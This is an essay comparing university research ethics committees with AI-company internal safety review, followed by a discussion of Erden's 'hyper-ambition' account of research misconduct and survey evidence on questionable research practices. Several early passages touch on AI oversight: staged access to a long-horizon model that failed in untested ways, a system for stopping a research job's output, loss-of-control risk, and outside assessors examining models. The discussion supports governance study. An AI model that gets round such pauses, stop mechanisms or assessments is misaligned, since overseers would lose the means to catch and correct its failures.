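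Reviewing a project in stages has a clear advantage over approving it once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that a limited number of staff used for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. An REC that had approved the model from its documents would probably have missed these failures too, and most RECs would have had no opportunity to review the project again.

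Company reviewers can also run the model themselves, and OpenAI has a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. A Twente reviewer reads an application and then relies on the researchers to report changes.

The main thing internal review lacks is independence. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has since said it will rewrite, a group of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards. Senior management can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The committee does have some power. According to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026), its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested delays to models. That is more public evidence of use than there is for the European enhancement guidance. Still, everyone involved in these decisions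 is responsible for an organisation that has reasons to release its products.

University committees aren't fully independent either, since their members work for the same institution as the applicants. The institution benefits from grants and publications. But a reviewer at Twente has little to lose if a colleague's study starts a month late.

The two kinds of review also look for different harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. One child's misdiagnosis would be too small a harm for the framework to cover, although OpenAI may deal with such harms elsewhere. An REC exists largely to notice harms of that size, at least when they affect research participants.

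In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models and safeguards on site. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These outside assessors can see far more than a university committee could, but OpenAI set up the pilot and published its rules, whereas a researcher at Twente cannot choose which committee reviews their work. It is also too early to know whether an assessor can publish a finding that the company dislikes.

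## Why codes of research integrity can fail

Universities also have trouble with unwelcome findings, even when no company has a product to protect. In 2006, a review article claimed that some nanoparticles pass straight through cell membranes. The next year, two researchers showed that the particles in a study the review relied on did not. By 2020, the review had been cited about 8,000 times and the refutation 64 times.

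Lévy, Mody and colleagues (2020) gave this as one of three examples in *Nano bubbles*, their proposal for NanoBubbles, a European project on how, when and why science fails to correct itself. The other two were the claim that nanoparticles are especially able to get from the blood into the brain, and the "protein corona", a new name for proteins sticking to particles, which scientists had already studied for decades. The project ran from June 2021 to May 2026, and the University of Twente lists Erden as the leader of the university's part.

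The proposal names AI and synthetic biology as comparable fields because both have grown suddenly and attracted massive investment. The team later added a smaller study of hype in AI, according to CORDIS's *Nano bubbles*, the project's official report up to May 2024. The comparison is reasonable in terms of money and hype, but correction may be easier in AI because rerunning a published model is often much cheaper than repeating an experiment on living cells.

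### The project's own ethics practice

Erden was also the project's ethics rapporteur. Under the proposal, Erden would run ethics sessions at the team's regular workshops, help colleagues apply to their universities' ethics committees, and monitor ethical issues until the project ended. Anyone on the project could approach Erden in confidence, and Erden liaised with an advisory board of four outside academics. According to the proposal, Erden had been an independent ethics expert for the European Commission since 2012.

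A project about other people's mistakes raises an unusual ethical problem because it can damage their reputations. The team planned to post public comments on 1,000 articles, and many of the articles' authors would be unhappy about it. It promised to write guidelines on doing this fairly and to consult Erden and the board if disputes arose. The team also applied its standards to itself. *Part of discovering truth is being able to say*, from LVTS, the French laboratory where Lévy works, announced the results of the first replication and called for others to replicate the team's own work.

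CORDIS reports that the team submitted its ethics documents on time, that every site obtained local clearance, and that members discussed ethics when they met in person about every six months. The report doesn't mention any decision that changed because of these procedures. Erden's *Ethics practice for science correction*, a talk about NanoBubbles at a research ethics conference in Bath on 6 July 2023, may have said more, but only its title seems to survive.

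### Toni and Sophie

The project also produced Erden's fullest argument about why researchers behave badly. *Hyper-ambition and the Replication Crisis* (Erden, 2024) begins with two imaginary academics in the same department who have both just got tenure and want promotion.

Toni wants rewards whether or not she has earned them. She makes time for powerful people and for colleagues with promising grant applications. She teaches well enough to get decent evaluations but leaves struggling students to someone else. When the department is busy, she neglects tasks that senior staff won't notice. She goes to a talk by Sophie, asks a lot of questions and uses Sophie's ideas without crediting her, because she thinks public talks are meant to inspire people.

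Sophie wants recognition for work she has actually done. She helps new colleagues, her own students and some of Toni's students. When a colleague called John asks a question that solves a problem for her, she decides to thank him in the paper. She also finishes marking that others left undone. After a year, Toni has three new papers, one of which contains Sophie's idea. Sophie has a draft that no longer looks new, and senior staff wonder whether she is ambitious enough.

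Erden deliberately keeps the story ordinary. Toni is driven by what Erden calls hyper-ambition, which is ambition so dominant that it can override a person's other motives and virtues. Toni fabricates nothing and her job is not at risk, so neither desperation nor pressure from a boss explains what she does. Ordinary ambition can be harmless, and Erden accepts that even hyper-ambitious people don't always do bad work.

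### The argument from motives

Erden distinguishes bottom-up measures, which appeal to researchers' own values and behaviour, from top-down measures, which are rules and incentives set by institutions and funders. The argument then has four steps:

1. Bottom-up measures work on their own only if researchers have fairly similar motives and tendencies.
2. Researchers' motives and tendencies differ a lot.
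3. Codes and appeals to integrity therefore mostly influence people who already care, and give them more to do, while others find ways around them.
4. Bottom-up measures therefore need robust top-down measures behind them.

Suppose the department adopts a code that tells staff to credit other people's ideas. Toni doesn't think she has taken anything, so she carries on. Sophie explains the code to her students and perhaps joins the committee that drafts the next version, which leaves her even less time to publish. Toni may meanwhile become an editor or a senior colleague whom younger researchers copy. She could even use integrity measures to her advantage. Scientists sometimes invite critics to challenge their work, and Erden points out that someone like Toni could use such a challenge to take down a rival.

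The argument applies best to codes that nobody enforces. Erden counts an employer's rules and guidelines as top-down measures, so the same code could be bottom-up in a department that only circulates it and top-down in one that investigates complaints.

The story is less convincing as an explanation of the replication crisis, the discovery that many published results do not hold up when other scientists repeat the studies. Toni treats Sophie unfairly, but Sophie's idea is just as true in Toni's paper as it would have been if Sophie had published it herself. Erden adds that someone like Toni could publish faster by cutting corners, which would make results less reliable, but this is an extra assumption. Nothing Toni does in the original story would make an experiment fail to replicate.

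Erden cites a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies and replicated only 39% of them, when at least 89% should have replicated. The figure depends on the test used to judge replication. Brooker's *An empirical investigation into the social, psychological, and structural correlates of researcher misbehaviour* (2026), a doctoral thesis, reports that 97 of the original studies found a statistically significant effect and 36% of those effects appeared again.

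A much larger replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, came out in April 2026. It covers 164 papers from 54 journals, and about 49% of them replicated. The replication rate ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen ways of judging success.

Those numbers show a widespread problem, but they are little evidence of motives. The thesis notes that an effect found among British students in 2005 might be absent among Chinese adults online in 2024, in which case nobody has done anything wrong. It also cites researchers who doubt that questionable research practices have much effect on replication rates. Erden uses "replication crisis" as an umbrella term for these practices, from sloppy reporting to fraud, which makes the link between them and failed replications look closer than it may be.

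### Changing what universities reward

Erden wants universities to judge how researchers achieve results as well as the results themselves. If someone won a large grant by leaving their other work to junior colleagues, the university should censure them and give the grant less weight. It should also reward a wider range of work, including teaching, administration and replication, and offer several routes to promotion. Some Dutch universities have begun such a scheme, called Recognition and Reward. Erden expects it to achieve only limited change without a broader shift in academic values.

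Under these rules, Sophie's help for students would count towards promotion. Catching Toni would be harder, because senior staff in the story don't know what she has left undone or where her idea came from. Erden doesn't say who would find out or what evidence they would need. A department could ask junior staff in confidence, but it would have to protect them from the colleagues they named. Erden also warns that collegiality could become one more metric to compete over, and Toni would probably do well on it.

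One reviewer of the paper objected that funders can make replication attractive to ambitious people by paying for large collaborations, which produce prominent papers. A hyper-ambitious researcher could then get ahead by doing something useful. NanoBubbles has since tried this on a small scale. According to Nature's *Nanoscience is latest discipline to embrace large-scale replication efforts*, the project offers money and laboratory resources to people who will spend a few months rechecking a 2012 study of particles meant to detect copper in living cells.

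Erden replied that this could be effective, but that extra incentives might not address all the harms of hyper-ambition, because the problem also lies in how people who have flourished under the current system tend to behave. Erden and the reviewer both seem right. If Toni ran a big replication project, the scientific record would improve, but Sophie would still be doing her marking. The reviewer's proposal therefore addresses the replication crisis better than it addresses the harms in Erden's story.

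### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A thought experiment can show how a code might fail, but not how many researchers are like Toni. The best recent test is a survey of 3,050 researchers, mostly in Europe. *Why researchers cut corners* (Brooker, 2026) uses it to compare people's motives with the questionable practices they admitted to. These included citing papers they had not read and leaving deserving junior colleagues off the list of authors, but not outright fabrication.

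Researchers driven more by ego and esteem, such as a desire for fame or a fear of looking like a failure, reported more questionable practices. Wanting promotion or a higher salary had no clear direct link with such practices. This fits Erden's distinction between hyper-ambition and ordinary ambition quite well, although the ego scale also covered political and social goals and its items were not strongly correlated with one another. Researchers who felt more pressure to publish also reported more questionable practices.

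All of these effects were small. A researcher one standard deviation above average on ego and esteem scored about 0.11 standard deviations higher on questionable practices. Brooker's model of motives explained about 9% of the variation between researchers, so most of the differences have other causes or are noise.

Two results fit Erden's account less well. Erden thinks success does not reduce hyper-ambition, but late-career researchers reported fewer questionable practices than those in mid-career. They may belong to a more careful generation, or admit to less. Brooker also looked for signs that pressure makes people with strong career or ego motives chase publications and citations harder, and found none. Pressure and personal motives seem to matter separately. Reducing the pressure might therefore improve everyone's conduct a little without affecting people like Toni more than others.

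Brooker and Erden differ most on what to do about values. Researchers who believed strongly that claims should be judged on their merits and stay open to scrutiny reported fewer questionable practices, and these beliefs were linked to such practices at least as strongly as publication pressure was. Brooker suggests that institutions should perhaps do more to foster such beliefs, a bottom-up measure. Erden would presumably answer that only people like Sophie will adopt them. A survey at a single point in time can't show whether a university can give people values they lack. It also relies on people to report their own behaviour, and Toni would say, and believe, that she had never stolen an idea.

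The evidence on whether ethics training reduces misconduct is mixed. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, a survey in Ethiopia, found no significant link between earlier training and misconduct, and notes that some studies elsewhere found a link while others did not. Training may also fail because the people who receive it have no power. In *Academic integrity across educational levels*, a study in four European countries, more than 28% of PhD students said they had let supervisors or other powerful people become co-authors without contributing significantly. A student can know the rule and still not dare to apply it to the person who will write their reference. This supports Erden's case for rules that someone else enforces.

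But Erden may underestimate codes in one respect. *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity* reports that researchers admit to questionable practices that they do not consider serious. Some of these researchers may be unlike both Toni and Sophie, and would behave better if someone explained why a common habit does harm. A code could help them, even without enforcement.

Top-down measures have also had little testing. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* reviewed 105 studies and found that only 15 directly measured whether an intervention made research more reproducible or replicable. Much of that work concerns data-sharing policies and reporting guidelines rather than promotion rules. Erden's diagnosis has some support, but the remedies are largely untested.

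### An inference for ethics review forms

Erden's paper discusses neither AI nor research ethics committees. Its argument can be applied to the forms these committees use, but Erden has not made this inference.

Ethics review is already a top-down measure when researchers need approval before they can start. But Twente's self-assessment and the two test questions in the enhancement guidance both depend on what the applicant chooses to answer.

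Suppose two teams want to train language models on posts from a public forum about depression. One team answers "maybe" to a question about sensitive data and explains that the model might reveal who wrote a post. The reviewer asks for changes, and the team loses three weeks. The other team reasons that anyone can read the forum, answers "no" and starts sooner. It has not exactly lied, just as Toni did not think she was stealing from a public talk. The careful team got the harder review, so its members may be less candid next time.

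Brooker's thesis counts misleading ethics applications among questionable research practices, so the worry is plausible. If Erden is right about motives, a reminder to answer honestly would mainly affect the first team. A committee could instead pick a few "no" applications at random and compare them with the data the team used. Erden's committee would have about 22 files a year to check if it picked one application in 50. It would need the authority to see the data, and a false answer would need to have consequences.

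This would not catch every problem. There seems to be no good estimate of how often applicants hide a problem, and many wrong answers are probably honest. Better questions would help more with honest mistakes. An applicant who sees no "sensitive data" in a public forum might still answer correctly if asked whether the model could reveal something about the people who wrote the posts.
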